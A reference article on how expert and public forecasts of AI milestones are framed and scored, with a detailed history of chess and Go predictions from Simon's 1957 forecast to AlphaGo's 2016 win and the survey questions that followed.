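# How expert forecasts of AI milestones change after a benchmark is reached

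## Asking whether and asking when

An AI milestone is a stated achievement that people forecast, such as a computer beating the best Go player, a car driving itself through a city, or machines doing every job more cheaply than people. Researchers, professional forecasters and the public have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and machines have now reached enough of the milestones to compare the forecasts with what happened. While a milestone looks remote, people tend to argue about whether a machine can reach it. Once a machine reaches it or comes close, they tend to argue instead about dates, stricter versions of the task, or other tasks. People often confuse the question of whether a machine can reach a milestone with the question of when it will, and following this change requires keeping the two separate.

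The board game Go shows the difference. After IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics proposed Go as the real test, because strong play seemed to need intuition and a feel for aesthetics. That year Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go fan, told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at it. His reason, according to Smithsonian Magazine, was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of study.

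Hut's answer was about when a computer would play strong Go. The weakness of the 1997 programs suggested that this was a long way off, but he did not claim that it was impossible. A stronger version of the intuition argument is that strong Go needs something no computer can have, so no computer will ever play it. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, disproved that version in March 2016 by beating the champion Lee Sedol. Hut was right that a computer could do it, but his estimate was about eighty years too late.

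### Milestones, benchmarks and the rule that decides

A benchmark is a fixed test or contest whose result shows whether, or how nearly, a machine has reached a milestone. The match against Lee was a benchmark for the milestone of beating the best Go player, but winning the match did not clearly mean reaching the milestone. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* lists three AlphaGo victories that might count: over Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015; over Lee; and over Ke Jie, then top of the world rankings, in May 2017. Someone who bet in 2010 that a computer would beat the best player by the end of 2016 would have won only if Lee counted as "the best". A resolution criterion is the written rule that settles such questions in advance, for example by naming the ranking list, the number of games and the handicap.

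Forecasts also differ in how much has to happen before they come true. This reference uses three stages:

- **Feasible:** a well-resourced lab could do it within a year.
- **Achieved:** someone has done it publicly.
- **Deployed:** it is in ordinary use.

The research group AI Impacts asked about feasibility in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents had to judge whether one of the best-resourced labs could do a task in under a year, ignoring whether any lab would choose to. Feasibility is useful to know but hard to check, because outsiders can see only public achievements, and a lab may have kept a result private or never tried the task. Anyone who grades feasibility forecasts against the public record will therefore tend to count too few tasks as feasible.

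### Splitting a forecast in two

Let *p* be the chance that a milestone is ever reached. Let *F(t)* be the chance that it comes within *t* years, supposing that it comes at some point. Then

P(reached by *t*) = *p* × *F(t)*

Forecasters answering a "whether" question estimate *p*, the probability that the milestone is ever reached, or the probability that it is reached before some distant cutoff. When asked "when", they estimate *F*, the distribution of dates on which it might be reached, usually assuming that it will be.

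A forecaster might put the probability that the milestone is ever reached at *p* = 0.6 and think that, if it is reached, the waiting time is exponential with a mean of 30 years. (With an exponential wait, ten years without success leave the expected remaining wait unchanged.) The probability *F* that the milestone comes within ten years, if it comes at all, is then 1 − e^(−10/30), or about 0.28. The forecaster's overall probability for the next ten years is 0.6 × 0.28, or about 17%.

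A colleague who is certain that the milestone will come, but expects to wait 54 years on average, would also give it a 17% chance within ten years. Over fifty years, the doubter's forecast is 49% and the colleague's is 60%. Over two centuries, the doubter's rises only to 60%, while the colleague's reaches 98%. So a ten-year forecast, taken alone, can't show whether someone doubts the milestone will come or just expects a long wait.

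### Two ways to ask for the same curve

Surveyors who want P(reached by *t*) for every *t* can ask for only a few points on that curve. They either name some years and ask for the probabilities (the fixed-years framing) or name some probabilities and ask for the years (the fixed-probabilities framing).

The questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) contains both kinds of question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents estimated how likely HLMI was in 10, 20 and 40 years. Others estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Everyone had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the answers leave out one reason HLMI might never arrive.

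Someone who thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached within twenty years should answer "50%" when asked about twenty years, and "twenty years" when asked for the 50% date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which covers the 2016 survey, describes the two framings as logically equivalent except that they sample different points on the probability curve, but reports that respondents did not treat them that way. Each researcher saw only one framing, so none contradicted themselves. But the surveyors assigned the framings at random, so the two groups ought to agree on average.

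Asking whether a milestone will be reached by a given year and asking when it will be reached produce very different forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of forecast from 2023 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The 837 researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% date 34 years away, while the 875 who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

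Both figures come from smooth curves that the surveyors fitted to each person's three answers and then averaged. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap also appears in the raw answers. Researchers asked when the probability would reach 50% gave a median answer of twenty years, while those asked for the probability within twenty years gave a median of 30%. The median reached 50% only for the question about forty years.

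The same check works for other milestones wherever one group's date matches a year the other group was asked about. One task in the 2016 survey was to compose a song good enough for the US Top 40. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% said ten years, while those asked for the chance within ten years said 27.5%. The table gives more cases from the 2016 and 2023 surveys, all medians. For occupations, the milestone is that machines can do the whole job better and more cheaply than a person.

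| Milestone | Survey | Years ahead | Probability, going by those asked for dates | Probability, from those asked about that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2016 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 2016 | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Surgeon | 2016 | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 2016 | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI | 2016 | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| HLMI | 2023 | 20 | 50% | 30% |

The effect is a strong tendency with exceptions, such as truck driving at ten years. In a sample of ten of the narrower 2016 tasks, the fixed-years group gave later forecasts on five, the same forecasts on three and earlier forecasts on two.

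The framing effect has recurred, though. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed a new group of AI researchers in 2019 and found that the fixed-probabilities framing made timelines for human-level AI 57% shorter. According to AI Impacts' *Chance date bias*, workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, also tended to give shorter timelines under this framing when asked about AI, so expertise in AI evidently doesn't cause the effect.

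### Where "never" goes

Doubt about *whether* a milestone will be reached may explain part of the gap. The forecaster with *p* = 0.6 can easily express this doubt when asked about fixed years, because the answers climb towards 60% and stop there. When the question asks for dates, the same forecaster's curve reaches 50% only after 54 years and never reaches 90%. The correct answer to the 90% question is therefore "never", but the form asks for a number of years. It is easier to assume that the milestone will come and answer on that basis, which gives 21 years for the 50% date and 69 years for the 90% date. Those answers leave out the doubt about whether the milestone will come, and readers of the results can't tell.

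If this were the whole explanation, dividing one group's probability by the other's would give *p*. For HLMI the result is 0.6 in both surveys, which is believable, though a ratio of two medians deserves only light weight. The explanation fails for truck driving. The ratio at twenty years is 0.83, yet researchers asked about fifty years gave 95%, so hardly any of them can have doubted that it would happen. Adamczewski found something similar for retail salespeople in 2023. The median answer for fifty years ahead was 90%, so again there was little doubt that the milestone would be reached. But the fixed-years group reached 50% only at twenty years, which is as late as the 85th percentile of answers from people asked directly for the 50% date. Naming the years somehow makes people more cautious, even when they expect the milestone to be reached.

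Few respondents write "never". In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues replaced such answers with 100 million years. In Adamczewski's tables, the mean time until HLMI reaches 90% probability is about 457,000 years, while the median is fifty. Four entries of 100 million among 875 answers would produce that mean, so probably about four people wrote "never". The answers alone don't show whether the other 871 all expected the probability to pass 90% some day, or whether some had doubts and filled in a number anyway.

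Researchers usually fit a gamma distribution to the answers in these surveys. Zhang and colleagues point out that this distribution eventually reaches 100%, even if the respondent thinks HLMI may never arrive. The published curves therefore hide most of the remaining doubt about whether HLMI will arrive, and show almost only when respondents expect it.

Nobody knows which framing gives better dates. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature, so they averaged the two, and later rounds of the survey did the same. The 2023 headline date for HLMI, a 50% chance by 2047, is such an average. The 17-year gap between the framings is larger than the 13 years by which the headline date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That movement is still meaningful because both rounds split respondents evenly between the framings. But comparing a fixed-years date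 from one survey with a fixed-probabilities date from another could show a shift of that size even if forecasts hadn't changed.

### Who answers, and how to score them

AI researchers are the most surveyed group. The 2023 survey went to researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 of them replied, about 15%. They know the technology well, but only 7.6% said that they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and Grace and colleagues describe them as experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

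Superforecasters are people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on subjects other than AI. In 2022 a group of them took part alongside experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The tournament asked how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm, by given years, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, so the outcome depends on one man's judgement. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters gave 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, while the experts gave 45.5% and 85%. The samples were small, with at most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts. Still, the experts' probability was more than twice as high for 2050 but only modestly higher for 2100, so most of the disagreement seems to be about when AGI will arrive rather than whether it will.

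Public forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold let anyone make a forecast and revise it at any time, so they are useful for tracking how opinion changes after a particular event. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, updated in June 2026, collects median predictions from both. Users predict a date for most statements, but for some they give the probability that the statement will come true by a set date. Readers of these sites therefore also need to check which question people were answering.

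Pollsters often don't ask the general public for a date or a probability. In a 2023 Gallup poll that Grace and colleagues mention, 75% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Nobody can later mark that answer right or wrong, because it has no year attached.

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts that include a probability and a deadline. It is the mean squared difference between the probabilities a person gave and the outcomes, counted as 1 if the milestone was reached by the deadline and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

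A forecaster who was confident that a milestone would arrive by the deadline gets the same penalty whether it arrives a week late or never, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues prefer whole curves to single points. "Whether" questions with no cutoff have a worse problem, because events can prove a forecast of "never" wrong but not a forecast of "eventually". Almost all the open-ended questions that have been settled will therefore be ones where the answer was yes, so a low success rate for people who said "never" is partly a result of which questions can be settled.

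## Chess and Go up to the AlphaGo match, 1957 to 2016

In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four forecasts for the next ten years. One was that a computer would become world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their reasons from Simon's speech. Newell, Simon and a colleague had written a program that proved mathematical theorems. Another program played a fair game of checkers, and several played rudimentary chess. Simon admitted that such programs were "still very few", but he thought they showed that researchers could now program heuristics, the rules of thumb people use when they have no sure method. If he was right, researchers could get a computer to play good chess by continuing the same work, which was progressing quickly.

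It took forty years for a computer to beat the world chess champion in a match, four times as long as Herbert Simon had forecast in 1957. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask him where his forecasts had appeared. In their email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon answered that he regarded them as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again in the same position. He had been right that a computer could win, which was not obvious in 1957.

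### What Dreyfus doubted

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent the summer of 1964 studying AI at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and attacked forecasts like Simon's in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). The *New Yorker* compared the two men in 1966 and summed up Dreyfus's view of a computer chess champion as "computers can't, and won't". In *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, Martin and Williams (2025) point out that this could mean "not ever" or "not within Simon's ten years". The prediction was correct if it meant ten years.

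Dreyfus's reasoning was more careful than the slogan. Martin and Williams reconstruct it as a process of elimination, in which a computer could master chess in only three ways:

- **Follow every line of play to the end.** The mathematician Claude Shannon had estimated that there are at least 10^120 possible games, so no computer could finish.
- **Use a mathematical shortcut.** The matchstick game nim has one: a short calculation on the rows of matches gives a winning move. Dreyfus assumed that chess has nothing similar, though he offered no general argument for this.
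- **Use heuristics to discard most moves, then study the rest in depth.** Dreyfus thought this would fail, because experts see promising moves through trained perception that they can't turn into rules. Part of their skill lies in knowing when to break the rules they do have.

He therefore listed chess as an "uncomputable game". But he also wrote that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, and he accepted that chess is such a problem. He held that computers could play championship chess in principle, but would not reach that level in practice with the available methods.

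Dreyfus's argument by elimination fails if his list of possibilities was incomplete, and Martin and Williams think it was. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, stored 700,000 past grandmaster games. When a position from one of those games came up, the program gave extra credit to moves that strong players had won with. This let it use expert judgement without anyone first having to write that judgement down as rules. Dreyfus may well have been right about how experts think, but his argument didn't help predict when a computer would beat them.

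Dreyfus lost a game to an MIT program, MacHack, in 1967, and AI researchers enjoyed retelling the story. The day after Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, the philosopher Daniel Dennett told Dreyfus on live television that it was time for sceptics "to start moving the goal posts". Dreyfus replied that he had said from the beginning that computers could, in principle, play at that level. His report does imply this, but it gives no dates for what computers could do "in practice", so nobody could have said beforehand at what point he would be wrong.

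### Levy's bets and the rating trend

In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, made his doubts much easier to check by betting the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie £500 that he would not lose a match to a computer within ten years. He recalled in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that the stake was more than half his annual salary. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, no program was good enough for a formal match until 1977, and in 1978 he won the bet by beating the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto. He won another bet covering the next five years. In 1989 he lost 0–4 to Deep Thought, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

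Levy was a strong player but far below world champion level, so his 1978 win also showed that Simon's timetable was wrong by a wide margin. By the mid-1980s Levy had begun to forecast differently. He took the performance ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the trend to the champion's level. His article *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986) dates from this period.

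Accounts differ on which year the extrapolation gave. Levy wrote in 2016 that the article had predicted 1997, the year a computer beat the world champion. But a contributor to Phelps and Whitley's Usenet thread *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993) took the date of 1994 from a book that Levy had co-written. The thread is better evidence because it was written before the outcome was known. Either way, the extrapolation was made more than a decade ahead and was within about three years of the correct date.

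A trend line worked well here because chess programs kept improving as long as hardware did. Faster computers could look further ahead, and each additional ply (one move by one player) raised a program's rating by 200 to 300 points, as Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). Chess ratings measure relative strength. A lead of *d* points corresponds to odds of about 10^(*d*/400) to 1, so a player 200 points ahead should win roughly three games in four.

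Experts who answered from judgement did worse. The 1993 thread also includes a poll that asked 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship when a program would be able to defeat the world champion. The median answer was about 2000, and the mean, excluding anyone who said "never", was 2005. Hsu said 1994, one respondent said "never", and Levy said 2014, twenty years later than the date from his own graph.

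Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, forecast 2000 in the poll, but by 1993 he had moved his forecast to 2010–2020. He had spent a couple of years working on how a program should judge an isolated pawn with a clear path to promotion. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, and Hyatt could distinguish these cases more easily than his program could. He concluded that search was already fast enough and that chess knowledge was missing.

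Hyatt may have been right about that. In Seirawan, Simon and Munakata's *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata attribute most of Deep Blue's improvement in its last year to better chess knowledge, since its speed had only doubled, which added a fraction of a ply to its search depth. If so, Hyatt correctly identified the obstacle but greatly overestimated how long IBM would need to overcome it.

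Contributors to the thread also noticed that the question needed a resolution criterion. One expected a computer to beat the champion in a single game in 1996 but not in a full match until 2020. Another accepted 1996 for a game but answered "never" for a match, predicting that a champion who had lost one game to a machine would see no reason to risk a match against a stronger one. A third pointed out that the chess federation FIDE did not let computers hold titles, so Simon's clause about the rules applied after all.

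Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in one game in 1996, and in May 1997 it won a six-game match against him by 3½ to 2½. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who had commentated on the match, wrote that a few months earlier he had expected Kasparov to win "quite easily". In the same article he wrote that there had been "an inevitability about the human's defeat", whether it came in 1997 or 2007.

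### Go becomes the test

According to Hsu, critics who pointed to Go after Deep Blue's win said his team had tailored its methods to one narrow problem. They predicted that no Go program would ever challenge the best players.

There were good technical reasons to expect Go to be harder for computers than chess. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explained them two months after Deep Blue's chess match. A chess player chooses among about 35 legal moves at each turn, and a Go player among about 200. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. A computer as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half per move to search Go as deeply as chess programs searched chess.

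Even if a Go program could have searched far enough ahead, it would have had no way to rank the resulting positions. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go all the stones are alike, and their value depends on whether the opponent can eventually surround and capture them. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force searching "completely and utterly worthless for Go".

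At the time, Piet Hut estimated that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go. His estimate reflected how weak the programs were, but he had no figure for how fast they were improving. Others also seem to have thought success was far off. A Taiwanese foundation had offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion, and the offer expired in 2000. According to the *Times*, Go programmers hoped for an extension of "another century or two".

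For Go, Levy correctly forecast that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994, and afterwards he repeatedly said that a computer would reach world champion level in about 2035. One reason was the size of the search. The other was that strong players often can't explain why a move is good. They talk about "better shape" but can't define it, and Levy did not see how programmers could make rapid progress without getting that knowledge from them. Dreyfus's third point was similar, but he took it as a reason to expect failure rather than delay.

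### Hsu's ten years

In 2007 Hsu forecast that the brute-force approach Fotland had dismissed could produce a champion-level Go machine within ten years, and he addressed both obstacles.

Searching *n* plies ahead with *b* moves at each turn means visiting *b*^*n* positions. Alpha-beta pruning drops a move as soon as the search finds that another is better, which cuts the total to about *b*^(*n*/2). Null-move pruning drops any line in which the program would still have a good position after skipping a turn. Applied repeatedly in the same search, the two methods together cut the total to about *b*^(*n*/4). A twelve-ply search in Go, with *b* = 200, would then visit about 200^3, or eight million, positions. Deep Blue's kind of search needed about four billion for twelve plies of chess.

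Judging those positions took the most computation. Hsu estimated that a program might have to search another thousand to a million positions for each one to find out which groups of stones would survive, even after reusing earlier results where possible. So he needed a machine up to a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He expected a factor of 100 from each of three sources: a faster design on a single modern chip, running 480 such chips together, and ten more years of hardware progress.

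Hsu did not expect the main rival method, Monte Carlo search, to play a significant part in beating the best players. In Monte Carlo search, a program evaluates a move by playing many random games from it. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a reply to Hsu's article, said Monte Carlo was obviously the most promising direction.

AlphaGo, which used Monte Carlo search, beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, within the ten years Hsu had forecast. Hsu deserves some credit for his reasons as well as his date, because AlphaGo used a great deal of hardware, as he had expected. But it did not use the brute-force search he had described. Silver and Hassabis (2016), who led the project at Google DeepMind, report in *AlphaGo* that Deep Blue had examined thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did.

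### A show of hands in 2012

In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery held a conference for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, and 33 winners of its Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, were due to attend. During one panel someone asked Ken Thompson, the inventor of Unix and a pioneer of computer chess, about Go. The moderator then took a vote on how long it would take a computer to beat the best players. He started at ninety years and came down in steps of ten. When he finally asked who expected it in less than ten years, one man in the audience raised his hand, and people laughed. A common summary is that none of the 33 prizewinners expected it within ten years.

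The vote doesn't support such an exact figure. The moderator never made clear whether "ninety years" meant "within ninety years" or "in about ninety years", and viewers of the recording have noticed that people in the audience seem to have understood it differently. A fair number raised their hands at "ten years". Some of them may have meant "ten years at most", which would have been right, and thought "less than ten" meant something even sooner. Many people never raised a hand, and 33 is the number of prizewinners on the programme, not a count of votes.

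Thompson had also spoken first. He recalled a computer chess championship in about 1980 where, he said, everyone else had been far too optimistic about when a machine would beat the world champion. His own forecast had been 2011, fourteen years after it actually happened, so he was poorly placed to warn others about optimism. The audience probably did lean late, but an eminent colleague had just warned it against optimism, and the moderator had started the bidding at ninety.

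### Programmers and players in 2014

Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, gave the best-known forecast of the period. In March 2014 his program beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda after starting with a handicap of four stones on the board. Alan Levinovitz, who covered the event for *Wired*, asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. His forecast was for an even game against a professional, which is an easier milestone than beating the best player in the world. AlphaGo won such a game nineteen months later.

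Levinovitz found that almost all programmers agreed computers would eventually win at Go and debated only when, while many Go players doubted it would happen at all. Will Lockhart, who directed a documentary about the game, said that people who knew how well professionals played were "not so sure".

The players had some evidence. Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sydney, had studied how easy it is to predict a player's move from the stones nearby. Moves became steadily more predictable as players improved to near professional strength, then became less predictable. He guessed that professionals draw on the rest of the board in some way that amateurs don't. Programs had recently stopped improving at about that level, so they might have hit the same barrier.

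Two months later, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) gave the programmers' view in *Go-bot, Go*. They also reported that progress had slowed over the previous few years. They still believed that programs would "eventually" play as well as human grandmasters, but gave no date. The players saw the slowdown as a sign of a possible limit, while the programmers saw it as a slow period like those they had been through before.

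### How the programs improved

The programmers' confidence came largely from Monte Carlo tree search, which Coulom introduced in 2006. It got round the problem of judging a position by not judging it at all. Schaeffer and colleagues describe four steps, which the program repeats until it runs out of time:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the tree of moves examined so far down to one of its ends.
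2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game is over.
3. Record the win or loss for every position on the path, and forget the random moves.
4. Add a new position to the tree.

If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time and random games after move B do so 54% of the time, A is probably better. When time is up, the program usually picks the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest win rate, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games are more reliable evidence than 7 wins in 10.

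Averaging the results of purely random games can hide a winning move, because a move that loses most of those games may still lead to a forced win. Coulom explained in a 2006 interview, which the blog Isegoria reproduced, that he improved on this method by having the program play a promising sequence more often as evidence for it built up. His computer played about 50,000 random games a second.

In August 2009 the program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top Go players, without a handicap on a small 9-by-9 board. Programs still needed handicaps on the full 19-by-19 board, and by 2014 the best were about as good as a very strong amateur.

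AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections. Silver and Hassabis explain what each one does:

- **The policy network proposes moves.** It looks at a position and predicts what a strong player would do, so the search can ignore most of the 200 or so legal moves.
- **The value network judges positions.** It estimates who will win from a given position, so the search does not have to follow every line to the end of the game.

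DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. To get beyond imitation, DeepMind then had the network play thousands of games against versions of itself and adjusted it to favour moves that had led to wins. DeepMind used self-play games like these to train the value network.

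Levy had raised the difficulty that experts could not explain how they played. The policy network avoided this by learning from their moves. Even without search, it beat the best earlier programs.

### Forecasts between the two matches

AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, in private in October 2015 and won all five formal games. Fan won two of five informal games played with less time per move, as Brundage (2016) notes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, along with a match against Lee Sedol in March. For nearly four months, almost no one who might have forecast when a computer would beat a professional knew that one already had.

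After the announcement, forecasters had six weeks to predict the match against Lee. They were now asking whether AlphaGo would beat him by mid-March, and hardly anyone still asked whether a computer could ever beat the best players.

Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* collected several views on who would win the match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose own program had solved checkers, said he would bet on Lee Sedol. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience, noting that chess computers had begun to beat grandmasters regularly in 1989 but had needed eight more years to beat Kasparov. Still, he thought AlphaGo could reach the top "within a year or two". Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. David Silver of DeepMind said his team would be very disappointed to lose,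 and Lee Sedol was confident that he would win.

Outsiders had good reason to be cautious. Fan Hui ranked between 600th and 700th in the world, according to Cauwet and Teytaud's *Human vs Machine*, and experts who had studied the games thought a player of Lee's strength would have won them comfortably. DeepMind's engineers agreed that the October version would have lost to Lee, but they said the program had become much stronger since then, and only they could test it. Cauwet and Teytaud, computer scientists who had worked on Go, concluded that DeepMind's optimism might well prove justified.

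Brundage, a policy researcher, started from the ratings DeepMind had published for AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds of thinking time per move. He extended that trend to about five minutes per move, closer to the conditions of the Lee match, and got a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee's level. Because this estimate left out any improvement in the program since October, he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning. He warned that extra hardware might help less at higher levels of skill.

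AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Lee's 78th move decided the fourth game, and the London Review of Books (2016) reports that Go fans named it the Touch of God. Schaeffer's estimate of a year or two was close, but his comparison with chess was not, because the step from beating a professional to beating one of the very best took eight years in chess and five months in Go. MindBlog's *Artificial intelligence ups its game* (2016) quotes a passage from *Science* that ranked Lee second in the world, so the win would not have met a forecast criterion that required beating the top-ranked player.

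### Whether AlphaGo came a decade early

Silver and Hassabis wrote in January 2016 that experts had expected such a win at Go to be at least ten years away, and many newspapers and magazines repeated the claim. Brundage doubted it. He knew of no careful survey of experts about Go, and the claim seemed to come from a few remarks, mainly Coulom's. But other people he asked had given him different answers. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told him that superhuman Go was at most five years away. At a gathering of game-AI experts at about the same time, the general view was that a serious effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

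In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the improvement in Go programs and projected that they would pass the best humans in four years. The table lists his date with the others. Errors are measured from the win over Lee in March 2016, except for Coulom's, which is measured from a win against any professional in an even game.

| Forecaster | Made in | Date forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | After 1994 | About 2035 | 19 years too late |
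| Hut | 1997 | 2097 or later | At least 81 years too late |
| Hsu | 2007 | By 2017 | None |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| Bowling | 2015 | By 2020 | None |

Hsu and Yamashita based their forecasts on a rate of improvement, in hardware or in playing strength, and both came close. Hut and Levy based theirs on how hard Go was and were wrong by decades. But six forecasts are very few, and people tend to remember forecasts because of how they turned out. Brundage, for example, published Bowling's forecast only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan, when the forecast already looked good.

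The trend Yamashita extrapolated was also less steady than his result suggests. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage accepts that anyone who had repeated the calculation in early 2015 would probably have got a later date. He had not worked out how much later, but he doubted it would have been ten years. A commentator's rough calculation supports his view. In 2012 the program Zen was less than five handicap stones below the best human players, and programs had been gaining about one stone a year for decades, which points to about 2017. The estimate could be off by a stone or two, and the commentator made it after the match, when the result was known.

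Much of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs came from hardware. The largest version that DeepMind tested used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, while Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. In DeepMind's tests, extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. Brundage estimated that with a single graphics processor, AlphaGo would have been only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook, which had its own strong Go program, had one or two.

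Brundage's argument does not explain the whole jump. On modest hardware, a single machine with eight graphics processors, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other programs. That record corresponds to a rating lead of more than 1,000 points, though the lead over the very best programs was probably smaller, since some of the opponents were weaker than others. Facebook's program used up to 64 graphics processors and was still playing at amateur level. The new networks must have contributed a good deal, and Brundage says it isn't clear how much of the gain would remain on equal hardware.

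He concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in published results, and might not have been ahead at all after allowing for the money, people and data behind it. This seems right in hindsight, but it would have been less help to someone making a forecast in 2014. They could have drawn Yamashita's line, but they would also have had to guess that a company was about to put far more resources into Go than anyone had before. Levinovitz's programmers had told him that processing power would have little to do with their eventual success, so they did not expect investment on that scale to make the difference.

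### What the forecasters said afterwards

In February 2016, before the Lee match began, Levy conceded that he had failed to allow for Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and a brilliant games player, deciding to take on Go. "So I was wrong," he wrote, "but at least this time I didn't bet on my prediction." When the journalist who had quoted Hut in 1997 asked for his reaction, Hut replied that he had been "way off, clearly" and that he found the result stunning. The Deccan Herald carried the journalist's article.

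In 1997 the journalist had written that a computer's victory over a Go champion would show that artificial intelligence was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". After the match he wrote that this no longer seemed so true. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist he interviewed, told him that AlphaGo fell short of human intelligence because it could not apply what it had learned even to a similar game with different rules, and because it needed millions of examples to learn patterns that people seem to pick up from a few. Before the end of 2016, surveyors asked AI researchers when a program would beat the best Go players after only as many games as a human champion plays.

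## How researchers' milestone questions changed after AlphaGo, 2016 to 2023

Two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Grace and colleagues began asking machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks. One task was to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. The surveyors noted that Lee had probably played about 50,000 games, while AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million against itself. The combined forecast of the 42 researchers who got this question gave an even chance of success within 17.6 years, or by about 2034.

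Hut, Levy and Coulom had forecast when a computer would win at Go, with no limit on how much it could practise. After AlphaGo won, the new question added such a limit.

### Moving the goalposts, or asking about something else

Some people would call this moving the goalposts. A sceptic who had doubted that computers could play strong Go could concede the match, doubt the stricter version, and do the same after the next success. The limit on games is also an unequal comparison, because a count of Lee's games leaves out his human eyesight, his teachers, and the books recording what other players had learned over centuries. AlphaGo would have exceeded the limit before any self-play, because its first training used 30 million human moves. That is about 150,000 games at 200 moves each, three times Lee's total.

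The question is defensible because it is about a different ability, sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from each example. This matters well beyond Go. A program can play itself a hundred million times because the rules are exact and each game takes little computation. Nobody can practise surgery that often, so a system that needs that much practice might be useless for surgery even if it is superb at Go.

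The surveyors also asked about learning from little experience in tasks other than Go. They asked when AI would beat novices at half of all Atari games after twenty minutes of play, and when it would recognise a platypus in nature photographs after seeing one picture of one. In a note on the Atari task, they said that an earlier program had beaten professional game testers at 47% of the games, but only after hundreds of hours of play.

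Accusing the survey of moving the goalposts seems unfair, because the researchers didn't use the new question to deny that AlphaGo had won, and asking about the old milestone again would have produced no forecast. The accusation would apply to anyone who cited the new question as proof that computers still couldn't really play Go.

The question's wording leaves a lot for a judge to decide. AlphaGo explores thousands of possible continuations while choosing a move, and it is unclear whether those count as training games if the program learns from them. It is also unclear whether a system may first read every Go book ever published.

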